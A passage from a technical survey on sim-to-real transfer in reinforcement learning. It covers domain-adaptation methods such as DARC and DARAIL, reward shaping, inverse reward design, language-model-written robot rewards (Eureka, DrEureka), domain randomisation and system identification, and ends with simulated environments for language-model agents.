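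Small differences in dynamics can be a problem for the correction. If every simulated action had a single, slightly wrong outcome, no simulated step could occur on the real robot, and every penalty would be infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore list the need for a sufficiently random source as their main limitation, and suggest adding noise to the source. They also found that DARC worked best on tasks with many possible solutions, only some of which fail in the target.

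### When the best policy does badly in the simulator

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is nearly optimal in the target if the best target policy earns a similar return in the source. DARC's policy may fall short of the best target policy by up to 4R_max√(ε/2), where R_max is the largest return any trajectory can earn and ε limits how far the policy may exploit differences between the environments. The road meets the condition exactly, since it returns 8.1 in both environments. But a policy that always takes the bridge has an ε of 0.69, which allows a shortfall of more than 20 points when the largest possible return is 10, so the theorem does not rule out the wrong choice.

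Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, tested what happens when the condition fails. They disabled a joint in the source, either always or 80% of the time, and left the target robot intact. The best target policy uses that joint freely, so it does badly in the source. In a second set of tests, they made gravity in the target 1.5 times as strong. They also proposed a method for this case, DARAIL, which the table compares with DARC. The last column is their reference score for the best policy in the target.

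| Difference and robot | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | DARAIL in the target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled source joint, half-cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Disabled source joint, ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Disabled source joint, walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Stronger gravity, half-cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Stronger gravity, ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
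| Stronger gravity, walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |

DARC's policy did worse in the target environment every time, and under stronger gravity the half-cheetah and the walker lost most of their score. DARAIL beat the reference with both walkers, so the reference is not a true upper limit.

Guo and colleagues explain the losses by what DARC optimises. It makes the agent's trajectories in the source resemble good trajectories in the target, but the same actions lead to different states once the dynamics change. DARAIL therefore treats DARC's source trajectories as demonstrations. It trains a second policy to pass through the same states in the target, whatever actions that takes. Most of this training also happens in the source, so each step carries a weight ρ = p_target/p_source, estimated with the same kind of classifiers. The reward can be written as

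R = ρ · r + (1 − ρ) · (−log D)

D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the new policy rather than from the demonstrations. ρ is 1 where the two environments agree, so the agent receives the plain task reward. It is 0 for a step that is impossible in the target environment, which leaves only the imitation reward.

This reward would solve the bridge example. A successful crossing has ρ = 0.5, so it earns 5 points plus half the imitation reward. If D is 0.5, the total is 5.35, which discounting reduces to 4.8, well below the road's 8.1. Multiplying the task reward by ρ accounts for how much reward a failure loses, which adding Δr does not.

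Imitation alone does not explain DARAIL's results. Without the task reward, the ant scored 3,239 with a joint disabled in the source and 990 under stronger gravity, both lower than DARC's scores. With the weighted task reward but no imitation, it scored 1,463 and 1,712. DARAIL uses more target data than DARC, but Guo and colleagues report that giving DARC the same amount did not improve its results.

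Comparisons by other groups are less favourable to DARC. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked methods on changes in friction, gravity, joint range, limb size and maze layout, giving each method a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target. No method was best across all changes. DARC was one of only two that did comparatively well with a simulated robot hand, but training an ordinary agent on the pooled data from both environments worked well on many tasks. A high score in the source did not reliably mean a high score in the target.

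Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation*, gave DARC and an ordinary agent 50,000 steps each in the target environment. DARC had another 50,000 in the source, yet its average score was lower on all three tasks. On a half-cheetah under changed gravity, it scored 1,269, against 3,770 for the ordinary agent. The differences on the other two tasks were small compared with the variation between runs. The training schedule was much shorter than in the original DARC experiments, which may have hurt DARC. The ordinary agent could also learn from rewards in the target, while DARC used target data only to train its classifiers. The result still suggests that correcting the simulator's reward is worthwhile mainly when target data are too scarce for direct training.

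### Choosing shaping weights by scores elsewhere

Sometimes a designer cannot record steps in the target at all but can learn how well a policy did there. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that tests network security. A client may be willing to report a score for the agent but not to reveal what happened on its network. Their method, GERS, uses such scores to choose a shaping term for training in the simulator:

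r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

The vector φ contains the robot's state and action, rescaled to comparable sizes, and ν contains a weight between −5 and 5 for each entry. For instance, a positive weight on body height gives the robot extra reward on every step that it stands tall, and nothing later cancels that reward. The term is therefore not potential-based and can change which policy is best.

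GERS relies on this. In the simulator, the task reward favours the bridge. Adding a potential does not change that, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the training dynamics, even when that policy is wrong for the real world. Suppose GERS instead adds a penalty for being on the bridge. The agent incurs it on the second step, where discounting reduces it by a tenth, so any penalty above 1 point makes the simulated agent take the road, which is the better route in reality.

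The search has an outer level, which chooses the weights, and an inner level, which trains policies.

1. A policy trains for 30 million steps in the standard simulator on the task reward.
2. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws 60 sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each set, a copy of the policy trains for another 81,920 steps in the same simulator on the shaped reward.
4. Each copy runs for four episodes in each of 25 validation environments, which return only the total task reward.
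5. CMA-ES shifts its distribution towards the weights that scored best, and the best copy becomes the starting policy for the next round.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to 100 rounds. The validation environments differ from the standard simulator in two physical parameters, each multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 3.0. The parameters are torso mass and gravity for a pendulum on a cart, and torso mass and floor friction for the other robots. The final test used 100 new environments from the same range. The table gives average scores over five runs. For domain randomisation, training used the 25 validation environments and the standard one directly, with full access to every step.

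| Robot | Plain training | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS had the highest average on two robots and domain randomisation on the other two. Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. This is weak evidence that the methods perform alike, because five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. The lowest p-value their test can produce with five runs is 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. GERS reached 0.0079 against plain training on the pendulum and the hopper, which means its worst run on each robot beat the best run of plain training.

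The improvement over plain training is therefore probably real on those two robots, but it may not come from the reward. GERS trains up to 6,000 policies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that the same selection might have found sturdier policies under the unmodified reward, but they did not run that comparison. They also report that the distribution of weights never settled, which they attribute to short training runs that made the rankings noisy. If the scores kept rising anyway, selection among policies becomes a more plausible explanation for the improvement. Training new policies from scratch on the final reward would help separate the two effects.

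On a wider grid, with factors up to 4.5, GERS policies usually still did well when one parameter was above 3.0 and the other was within range, but their performance dropped sharply when both were far outside the range.

Each score carries little information, so the method needs many of them. Over 100 rounds, the search uses about 490 million simulated training steps and 600,000 validation episodes, while domain randomisation trained for 50 million steps. If each validation episode took ten seconds on a single physical robot, all of them would take 69 days of continuous running. GERS is more practical where the validation environments are simulators that their owners keep private.

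### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design leaves the training alone and changes how an agent interprets its reward in a new environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what they really want. Let w̃ be the weights of the written reward, w* those of the true one, and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, such as the number of steps on grass. The model is

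P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(κ w* · φ̃)

The constant κ represents how competent the designer is. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

If the training environment has no lava, the feature total for lava is zero whatever the robot does. The designer is therefore equally likely to choose a given written reward whether the true reward penalizes lava heavily or not at all. Even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero, that weight is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about the true penalty as it was before it read the reward.

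The agent then plans cautiously. It draws a sample of possible true rewards, assumes the worst of them for each step, and chooses the trajectory with the highest total:

max over trajectories of Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. They counted how often the robot crossed lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward did not account for it. A robot that took the reward literally would drive through lava if that was the shortest way, while one that used inverse reward design went around.

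Another version tested a reward that relied on a coincidence. Two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but at test time lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The training data did not show which sensor the designer cared about, so the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

In the harder versions, the robot received no label for lava, only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer derived a reward from examples of dirt, grass and target only. When the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, inverse reward design still kept the robot off the lava. When the designer first trained a classifier to identify the terrain, every method did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled a robot that took the reward literally. Inverse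 reward design did worse because it had to infer a linear reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers.

A robot this cautious assumes the worst about anything new, so it avoids unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold, as well as hazards such as lava. In the bridge example, if the reward has a separate weight for each route, an agent trained in the simulator never uses the road. The written reward is then weak evidence that the road is acceptable, so a cautious agent might avoid the road even though it is the better route.

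Worst-case planning also depends on where each feature's zero point is set. Adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which step looks worst, although it does not affect ordinary planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point, and the average behaviour in training worked best. They think this was because their training and test maps were so similar, so the choice may not suit a larger change. Their version also assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, and computing the probabilities requires solving many planning problems. They did not test it with rewards written by people.

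Asking the designer would be less wasteful than avoiding everything new, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be essential. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version of the method in which the designer writes a reward as usual and the system then asks about states whose reward is uncertain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about how designers choose rewards but allows the true reward to come from a different family than the written one. This loosens the linear restriction, as long as the probabilities can feasibly be computed.

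### What each method needs from the target

| Method | Information from the target | Amount in the published tests | Main gap in that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARC and DARS | Individual steps, without rewards | Usually one for every ten simulated steps | What a failure costs |
| DARAIL | Individual steps, without rewards | One for every 100 simulated steps, plus those for DARC | Steps that the simulator never produces |
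| GERS | Total scores | Up to 600,000 episodes | Why a policy failed |
| Inverse reward design | None to infer the reward | None | Whether something new is good or bad |

Inverse reward design infers the reward without any information from the target environment, but the agent still has to plan there. The Lavaland robot planned with an accurate map of each test environment. An agent that knows the bridge may collapse can consider how bad the river might be. If it still relies on the simulator's dynamics, it will expect to reach the goal and see no reason for caution. The method therefore addresses a reward that doesn't cover new situations, but the agent must learn about the new dynamics some other way.

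It is also the only one of these methods whose published test optimised a reward afresh in the changed environment. The other tests measured policy transfer.

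## Trials on real robots

Most trials on physical robots measure how well a policy transfers, but they can also provide evidence about a reward if they compare two policies that differ only in the reward used to train them. The best-known example comes from DrEureka, the system in which a language model wrote rewards for the Go1.

### Where the machine differs from the simulator

Real feet and floors deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can switch between sticking and slipping within one step. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the simplified contact in simulators can create forces that don't exist in reality. These forces affect the robot's speed, but the speed-tracking term in a walking reward measures only the speed itself. If a simulated foot slides with too little resistance, a robot can earn the full speed reward while dragging a leg that would catch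 on a real floor. The foot air-time term also depends on simulated contact, which determines when a foot has touched down.

Motors are another source of error. The Go1's low-level controller turns each target position into torque, where q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed:

τ = 20(q_target − q) − 0.5q̇

A target half a radian ahead of a stationary joint calls for 10 newton metres of torque. Most simulated motors deliver that immediately, but real motors lag, have play in their gears, and sit behind electronics that cap current and voltage. A policy can therefore earn speed reward in simulation from bursts of torque that real motors would deliver late or not at all. The torque penalty barely discourages this, because at the weight of 0.00001 in the walking reward shown earlier, twelve motors at 10 newton metres each reduce the reward by 0.012 per step, while speed tracking adds up to 1.0.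 The action-rate penalty limits sudden commands more directly, but filters in the hardware may alter those commands before they reach the motors.

Delays matter most for the penalties on tilting and rocking. A simulated policy can keep both small by correcting every wobble quickly and forcefully. On hardware, sensing, communication and motor electronics all add delay, and a robot running at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. A late correction may push the body when it is already swinging back and make the wobble grow.

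Sensor errors affect any reward term that the simulator computes from exact values, such as speed and body height, because on a real robot the policy has to act on sensor readings. Simulators often add noise that is independent between readings, and a policy that remembers 25 readings can average this noise down to a fifth of its size. Real sensor errors tend to persist, and averaging does not remove a constant error. A policy that learned to hold 2 metres per second in simulation may therefore hold a different speed on the real robot.

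### Eureka selects rewards by simulated score

Ma and several of the same colleagues introduced Eureka, the predecessor of DrEureka, in 2023. It automates the trial-and-error loop that human designers use.

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the Go1 experiments, receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of rewards as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward in simulation.
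3. The simulator scores each policy on a task metric that a person has supplied.
4. The language model receives the best reward, its score and the values of its terms during training, and writes the next batch.

*MimicAgent* (Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a default of five rounds of 16 rewards, so the winning reward is the best of 80 and is subject to simulation optimisation bias. The feedback can be very effective within the simulator. In one round of a task where the Go1 balances on a ball, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5 and rewrote the height term, and the average task score during training rose from about 116 to 408.

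For running on flat ground, Eureka settled on this reward, where v is forward speed, a_t the current action and ω the body's rate of rotation:

r = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25|a_t − a_(t−1)| − 0.25‖ω‖

Besides encouraging speed, the reward penalised jerky actions and body rotation, but it had no term for body height or foot position. The simulated robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. When Ma and colleagues put the policy on the real robot, it fell on its face at the starting line.

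The task metric could not have revealed this failure in advance, because it also depends only on the speed v. It sums exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25) over an episode. The policy that failed on the real robot averaged 1.83 metres per second in simulation, and a steady 1.83 scores 0.89 per step. DrEureka's reward later produced a policy that averaged 1.70 in simulation, and a steady 1.70 scores only 0.70. Selecting by simulated score would therefore have favoured the first policy's reward. Ma and colleagues describe this as a general risk, because policies can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, which leads the search towards rewards without safety terms.

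### DrEureka adds a safety instruction and a range of physics

DrEureka keeps the loop but changes the instructions. GPT-4 now learns that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg movements, and joints kept away from their limits. Some of the knowledge in the resulting reward therefore came from people. GPT-4 combined the requirements by multiplying them:

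r = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) × L × exp(−0.1‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖)

Here h is the height of the torso, g the direction of gravity in the robot's own frame, and g₀ that direction when the body is level. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, running faster cannot make up for a badly placed body. A torso 14 centimetres too low halves the whole reward, and a joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero. The human-written reward for the same robot also strongly discourages crouching. The same 14-centimetre error lowers that reward by 0.012, more than half of the 0.02 available for perfect speed tracking, but does not lower Eureka's reward.

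The shape of the speed term also helps learning. Under both machine-written rewards, a robot standing still earns about 14% of the speed term's maximum, and noticeably more if it speeds up slightly. Under the human-written reward, standing still earns almost nothing. This is probably why DrEureka's reward worked in simulation without a gradual increase in the commanded speed.

DrEureka then chooses how to randomise the simulator. It takes the policy trained on the new reward and changes one physical parameter at a time, leaving the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the feasible range, which Ma and colleagues call a reward-aware physics prior. The initial search included absurd values, such as moving the centre of mass by 10 metres or changing gravity enough to reverse it. The test limited these changes to 10 centimetres and about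 a tenth of normal gravity. It did not narrow the friction range, because the policy succeeded at both ends, 0 and 10.

GPT-4 receives the feasible ranges, picks narrower ones within them, and explains its choices. In one configuration it chose friction between 0.5 and 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles and grass. This step uses general knowledge about floors that the feasibility test cannot supply. The test also changes only one parameter at a time, so a policy that works with a heavy load or a weak motor may fail with both.

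### Results on the Go1

GPT-4 generated 16 sets of ranges. Ma and colleagues trained policies on each set with three random seeds and ran the policies on the five-metre track. The table compares these policies with the alternatives the team tried. The margins are standard deviations.

| Reward | Randomisation | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
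| Eureka | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full feasible ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within the feasible ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without the feasible ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within the feasible ranges, average | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
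| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within the feasible ranges, best | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The comparison between 0.00 and 1.21 isolates the effect of the reward, because neither policy was trained with randomisation. It shows that the choice of reward can determine whether a policy transfers to hardware. But each figure comes from one reward found in one search, with three seeds on one robot. The two rewards also differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether the height term, the joint limits or the multiplication made the difference. Another search with the same safety instruction might have produced a worse reward.

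DrEureka's advantage over the human design seems to come mostly from the randomisation. With the human-chosen ranges, the robot moved at 1.35 metres per second using DrEureka's reward and 1.32 using the human-written one. The comparison isn't exact, because the human-designed policy had to learn a range of speeds and DrEureka's only one. DrEureka's average of 1.66 is a fairer figure than its best result of 1.83, because Ma and colleagues identified the best policy by running all of them on the robot. They could not pick it in simulation, where each policy had trained under different physics.

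They tried the method on two other tasks. In one, a robot hand rotated a cube by 4.67 radians on average in up to 20 seconds, against 3.24 for the human-designed policy. However, it dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held on for the full 20. In the other, the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, but the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, compared with 11 in heavily randomised simulation, while a person held it on a horizontal leash to protect it from falls. The policy coped with physics that no simulator setting could reproduce, but without a comparison it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed.

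### Machine-written rewards since DrEureka

Field, Yang and colleagues (*Text2Touch*, 2025) extended the approach to a four-fingered hand with touch sensors, which had to rotate an object in mid-air with its palm facing up or down. They asked five language models for 2,000 rewards in total, ranked them by short training runs of 150 million steps, and trained with the best ones for 8 billion steps. They copied the later stages of training and deployment from the project that had produced the human-written reward, so those stages can't explain a difference in results between that reward and the generated ones.

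In simulation, the best reward from each language model produced 5.26 to 5.48 rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the human-written reward. The machine-written rewards were also simpler, using 5 to 12 of the simulator's variables instead of 66. But their episodes lasted 23 to 24 seconds, compared with 27 for the human-written reward, which suggests that the hand lost control of the object sooner. On the real hand, Field and colleagues report that the machine-written rewards gave both faster and more stable rotation. The simulation results therefore predicted which rewards would be faster but apparently not which would be more stable. Differences in sensing as well as physics may explain this reversal, because the simulated policies received the object's exact position, while those on the real hand had only touch and joint readings.

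A fault that is obvious on video, such as the Go1's dragging hip, may not show up in the scores. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe the same kind of fault in a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs to earn the reward for moving forward. Their system shows recordings of each simulated policy to a model that can interpret video. It also keeps a tree of every reward tried, so that the search can return to an earlier one when a change makes things worse.

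Sadikoglu and colleagues ran one of the resulting policies, a trot, on a real Go2, the successor to the Go1. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the policy stepped more regularly and coordinated its diagonal legs more consistently than either the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward, though the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs closer to exact synchrony. The trials confirm that the gait transferred to a real robot, but the researchers compared their method with Eureka and other machine-written rewards only in simulation.

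The video's contribution is also uncertain. Removing the history of earlier attempts cut average accuracy on three simulated tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%. The reported margins come from repeated runs of one selected policy, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated. Video models also make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of robot manipulation failures on which the best of 13 video models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

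Nayak and colleagues argue that a language model can describe a movement more easily than it can write a reward for it. In MimicAgent, the model writes code that traces the path of the robot's body and feet, ignoring forces. A policy then trains in a physics simulator to imitate the path as closely as it can. On a real Go2-W, a version of the Go2 with wheels on its feet, five skills, including walking on two legs, succeeded in 23 of 25 trials. They tested Eureka only in simulation and on other skills, and 57 people rated most of its movements as a poorer match to the description than MimicAgent's.

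Imitation still requires a reward, and a policy can sometimes earn it without performing the skill. Nayak and colleagues assessed 51 simulated skills and found that four, all jumps or turns on the spot, did not match their descriptions. For this class of skill, they calculated that a robot could stay in place, move its joints as if performing the skill, and still collect between 96.5% and 99.3% of the reward for a perfect performance. Some of the generated paths also kept the robot in the air for longer than gravity allows. A policy cannot reproduce such a path, so training favors imitating the joint movements on the ground.

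In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, published in November 2026, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues asked language models to design the whole training problem, including the actions, the reward and the rules for ending an episode. On a simulated humanoid, the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, produced a working simulation in nine of ten attempts, but none trained a policy that met the standard for walking. The researchers' own system, which checks each part of the design before writing the next, succeeded in four of ten. The causes of failure included rewards with too many requirements and extra terms so large that they outweighed the task. Newer models may do better, but these figures measure only success in simulation. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on the physical machine.

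### Twenty terms or fewer than ten

Roboticists disagree about how much shaping a real robot needs. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes tuning difficult and the results fragile. They trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with fewer than ten reward terms. They rewarded the robots for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting their feet to a set height, and staying upright. They penalised a tilted torso, joints far from their normal pose, turned or crossing feet, and jerky actions. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies then ran on the real robots.

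The argument for using many reward terms is that each one rules out a behaviour that works only in simulation. The Go1's dragging gait shows what can happen when a term is missing. Supporters of short rewards can reply that every extra term needs a weight, that weights interact, and that a designer can check those interactions only in the simulator. The theory discussed earlier supports this reply, because ordinary penalties can change which behaviour is best once the dynamics change.

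The number of reward terms may not be the right comparison, however, because Seo and colleagues moved much of the guidance out of the reward. An episode ends if anything except a foot touches the ground, which prevents crawling and dragging without a penalty term. They also limit actions to the range of each joint and add mirrored copies of the training data to encourage symmetrical steps. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer. Large penalties at the start could make every time step a net loss, so the robot would do best by falling over at once to end the episode. The reward for staying upright also helps counter this.

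The MimicAgent paper describes its method as an alternative to reward shaping, yet the reward has seven imitation terms plus penalties on jerky actions, joint speed, joint acceleration and exceeding the motors' limits. The method avoids much of the usual tuning because every skill uses the same reward with a different reference movement.

The Go1 trials come closest to a direct test on hardware. The twelve-term human-written reward and DrEureka's five-term reward produced almost the same real speed under the same randomisation, while Eureka's three-term reward failed. The hand in Text2Touch also did better with much simpler rewards. These results suggest that a short reward can be enough if it includes the right terms. Seo and colleagues do not report a matching trial of a long reward on their humanoids, so their work shows that fewer than ten terms can be enough, but not that adding more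 would have done harm.

Researchers agree more about penalising jerky actions. Every reward discussed here for a walking robot does so in some form, although neither DrEureka's nor the short humanoid reward penalises torque. DrEureka's reward, which has stricter requirements for posture and smoothness than Eureka's, produced a slower gait in simulation, but only its gait worked on the real robot. A designer who judged each term by its effect on the simulated score would have removed the ones needed on the real robot. However, Ma and colleagues warn that a safety term large enough to dominate the reward may leave the robot hardly moving.

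### How much to randomise

The usual remedy for a brittle policy is domain randomisation, though a reward can also rule out some fragile movements. In 2017 Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while they varied properties such as mass and friction. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. Their reward was sparse, so the success did not depend on shaping. They also gave the policy a memory, which let it infer the current physics from recent movements.

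Randomisation helped on the Go1 too, but how much depended on the ranges. With DrEureka's reward, when GPT-4 knew the feasible ranges, its choices added 0.45 metres per second to the average real speed. Human-chosen ranges added too little to distinguish from chance with so few seeds. When GPT-4 chose without knowing the feasible ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that Ma and colleagues recorded their speed as zero, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. The average was 0.09 metres per second, which implies that the remaining policy ran at about 1.4, so an uninformed choice could still succeed by luck.

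Training on wide ranges can cause harm even when the policy copes with them. Policies trained on the full feasible ranges used more torque on the real robot than those trained on GPT-4's narrower ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to extreme friction values, which force the robot to push harder than a normal floor requires.

Training on varied floors can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast gait scores 1.0 on a grippy floor but falls and scores 0 on a slippery one, while a slow gait scores 0.6 on both. If 30% of the training floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 0.7 and training favours it. If half are slippery, it averages 0.5 and training favours the slow gait. On a real floor with good grip, the robot then scores 0.4 less than it could have. A policy with a memory can avoid some of this loss by detecting the slip and changing its gait, which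 is one reason the policies for the Go1 and the Go2-W receive a history of recent readings.

In June 2026 Morgenstein, Masetty and two colleagues argued that excessive randomisation makes policies conservative, and that more careful measurement of the robot has replaced the practice. The second claim seems too strong. Seo and colleagues vary friction, mass, motor response and delays, and push the robots at random. For imitating human movements, they use more randomisation than the method they built on, because it made the real robot's behaviour more stable. Nayak and colleagues also use randomisation in both stages of their training.

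How much randomisation a robot can tolerate also depends on the learning algorithm. When Seo and colleagues pushed the simulated humanoids every one to three seconds, the standard algorithm, PPO, struggled, but two algorithms that reuse old data learned quickly. So if randomisation appears to impede learning, a different algorithm may be able to handle it with the same reward.

Morgenstein and Masetty argue mostly about realism rather than randomisation. They point out that a larger robot needs stiffer joint control. If every dimension grows by a factor c, the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the available torque only as c³. On a robot twice the size, a target half as far from the joint's current position therefore requires full torque. An untrained policy explores by choosing targets at random, so on a large humanoid it keeps hitting the torque limits and learns little. Lowering the stiffness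 makes learning easier but the simulation less realistic.

One proposed method trains a first policy to learn the movement in an idealised simulator with soft joints, no delays and no torque limits. A second policy then trains in a realistic simulator to reproduce the positions of the body, using whatever forces that requires. A walking policy trained this way ran on the real Apollo, a full-size humanoid robot. As in MimicAgent, the reward in the realistic stage is based on a movement instead of the forces that first produced it, so it should depend less on the first simulator's errors. The paper reports no comparison with ordinary training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

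### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Instead of training for many possible robots, engineers can measure the one in the laboratory and adjust the simulator until it responds to commands as the real machine does. This is called system identification. Engineers often fit delays and the controller's frequency as well as mass and friction.

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), Miller, Yu and colleagues fitted a simulator to Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They used CMA-ES, the search algorithm in GERS, to adjust parameters they could not easily measure, reducing the difference between the distributions of simulated and real measurements. With policies trained in the fitted simulator, Spot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. The two controllers differ in many other ways, so this comparison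 doesn't show how much of the speed came from the fitting.

Adjusting parameters cannot fix a simulator that leaves out relevant physics. For example, no value of friction or mass makes a rigid ball soft. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network on the remaining errors and use it to correct the simulator. Some methods correct the predicted next state, while others change the action before the simulator applies it, so that the outcome matches the real robot. Researchers have used such corrections to model air resistance on fast drones and the behavior of soft robots driven by air pressure.

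Fitted values can also become inaccurate as the robot's parts wear and its motors heat up. Morgenstein and Masetty add that values fitted for one simulator may not suit another, because each solves the equations of motion differently. A team that has already fitted one simulator can therefore find it impractical to switch.

Fitting the simulator also doesn't update the reward, whose weights designers may have chosen under the old dynamics. Fitting removes some of the errors that a policy could exploit, but designers still need to retrain and compare rewards in the corrected simulator before relying on their earlier ranking of the rewards.

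## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

Language-model agents call software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or answering customers, and they too learn in simulations. These simulations model software and people instead of physics, and designers again add terms to a sparse reward to speed up learning.

### Tools, pages and users as dynamics

Suppose an agent at a mock airline's help desk has to move a customer to a different flight. The state includes the booking database, the customer's wishes and the conversation so far. An action is either a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a program and fills in its parameters, such as a booking number. The dynamics T(s' | s, a) determine what comes back, which may be a list of flights, a new web page, or a reply from a second language model playing the customer. At the end, a program might check the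 database and award 1 point if the customer is on the right flight.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training with 32 attempts per task. As with robots, a sparse reward gives no guidance if all the attempts at a task score the same.

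Developers can generate such environments in bulk. *Agent-World* (2026) trained two models across many synthetic tool environments in which programs computed the reward, and the reward rose steadily for both. *TRACE*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, instead compares an agent's successes and failures to find the skills it lacks, then builds a synthetic environment to train each one. This raised scores on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by 14.1 points, about twice the gain of the best alternative. Training in one simulation therefore helped in another, but the lab chose the skills based on the agent's observed failures, so the result doesn't show how the agent would handle unanticipated changes.

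### Four gaps

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics framework to language-model agents and traces the performance gap between simulation and real use to four sources.

| Gap | What differs in real use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent reads | A customer writes in Chinese, and the agent copies a Chinese value into a tool that accepts only English |
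| Action | Which tools the agent can call, and how its calls take effect | Two tools share a name, but one has the wrong parameters |
| Transition | What happens after a call | A tool that always worked in training times out |
| Reward | What counts as success | Training scored only accuracy, but real calls also cost time and money |

Liu and colleagues reproduce results from Zheng Luo and co-workers in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is probably much rarer in their training data. This suggests that most of the errors came from the form of the values rather than from misunderstanding the request.

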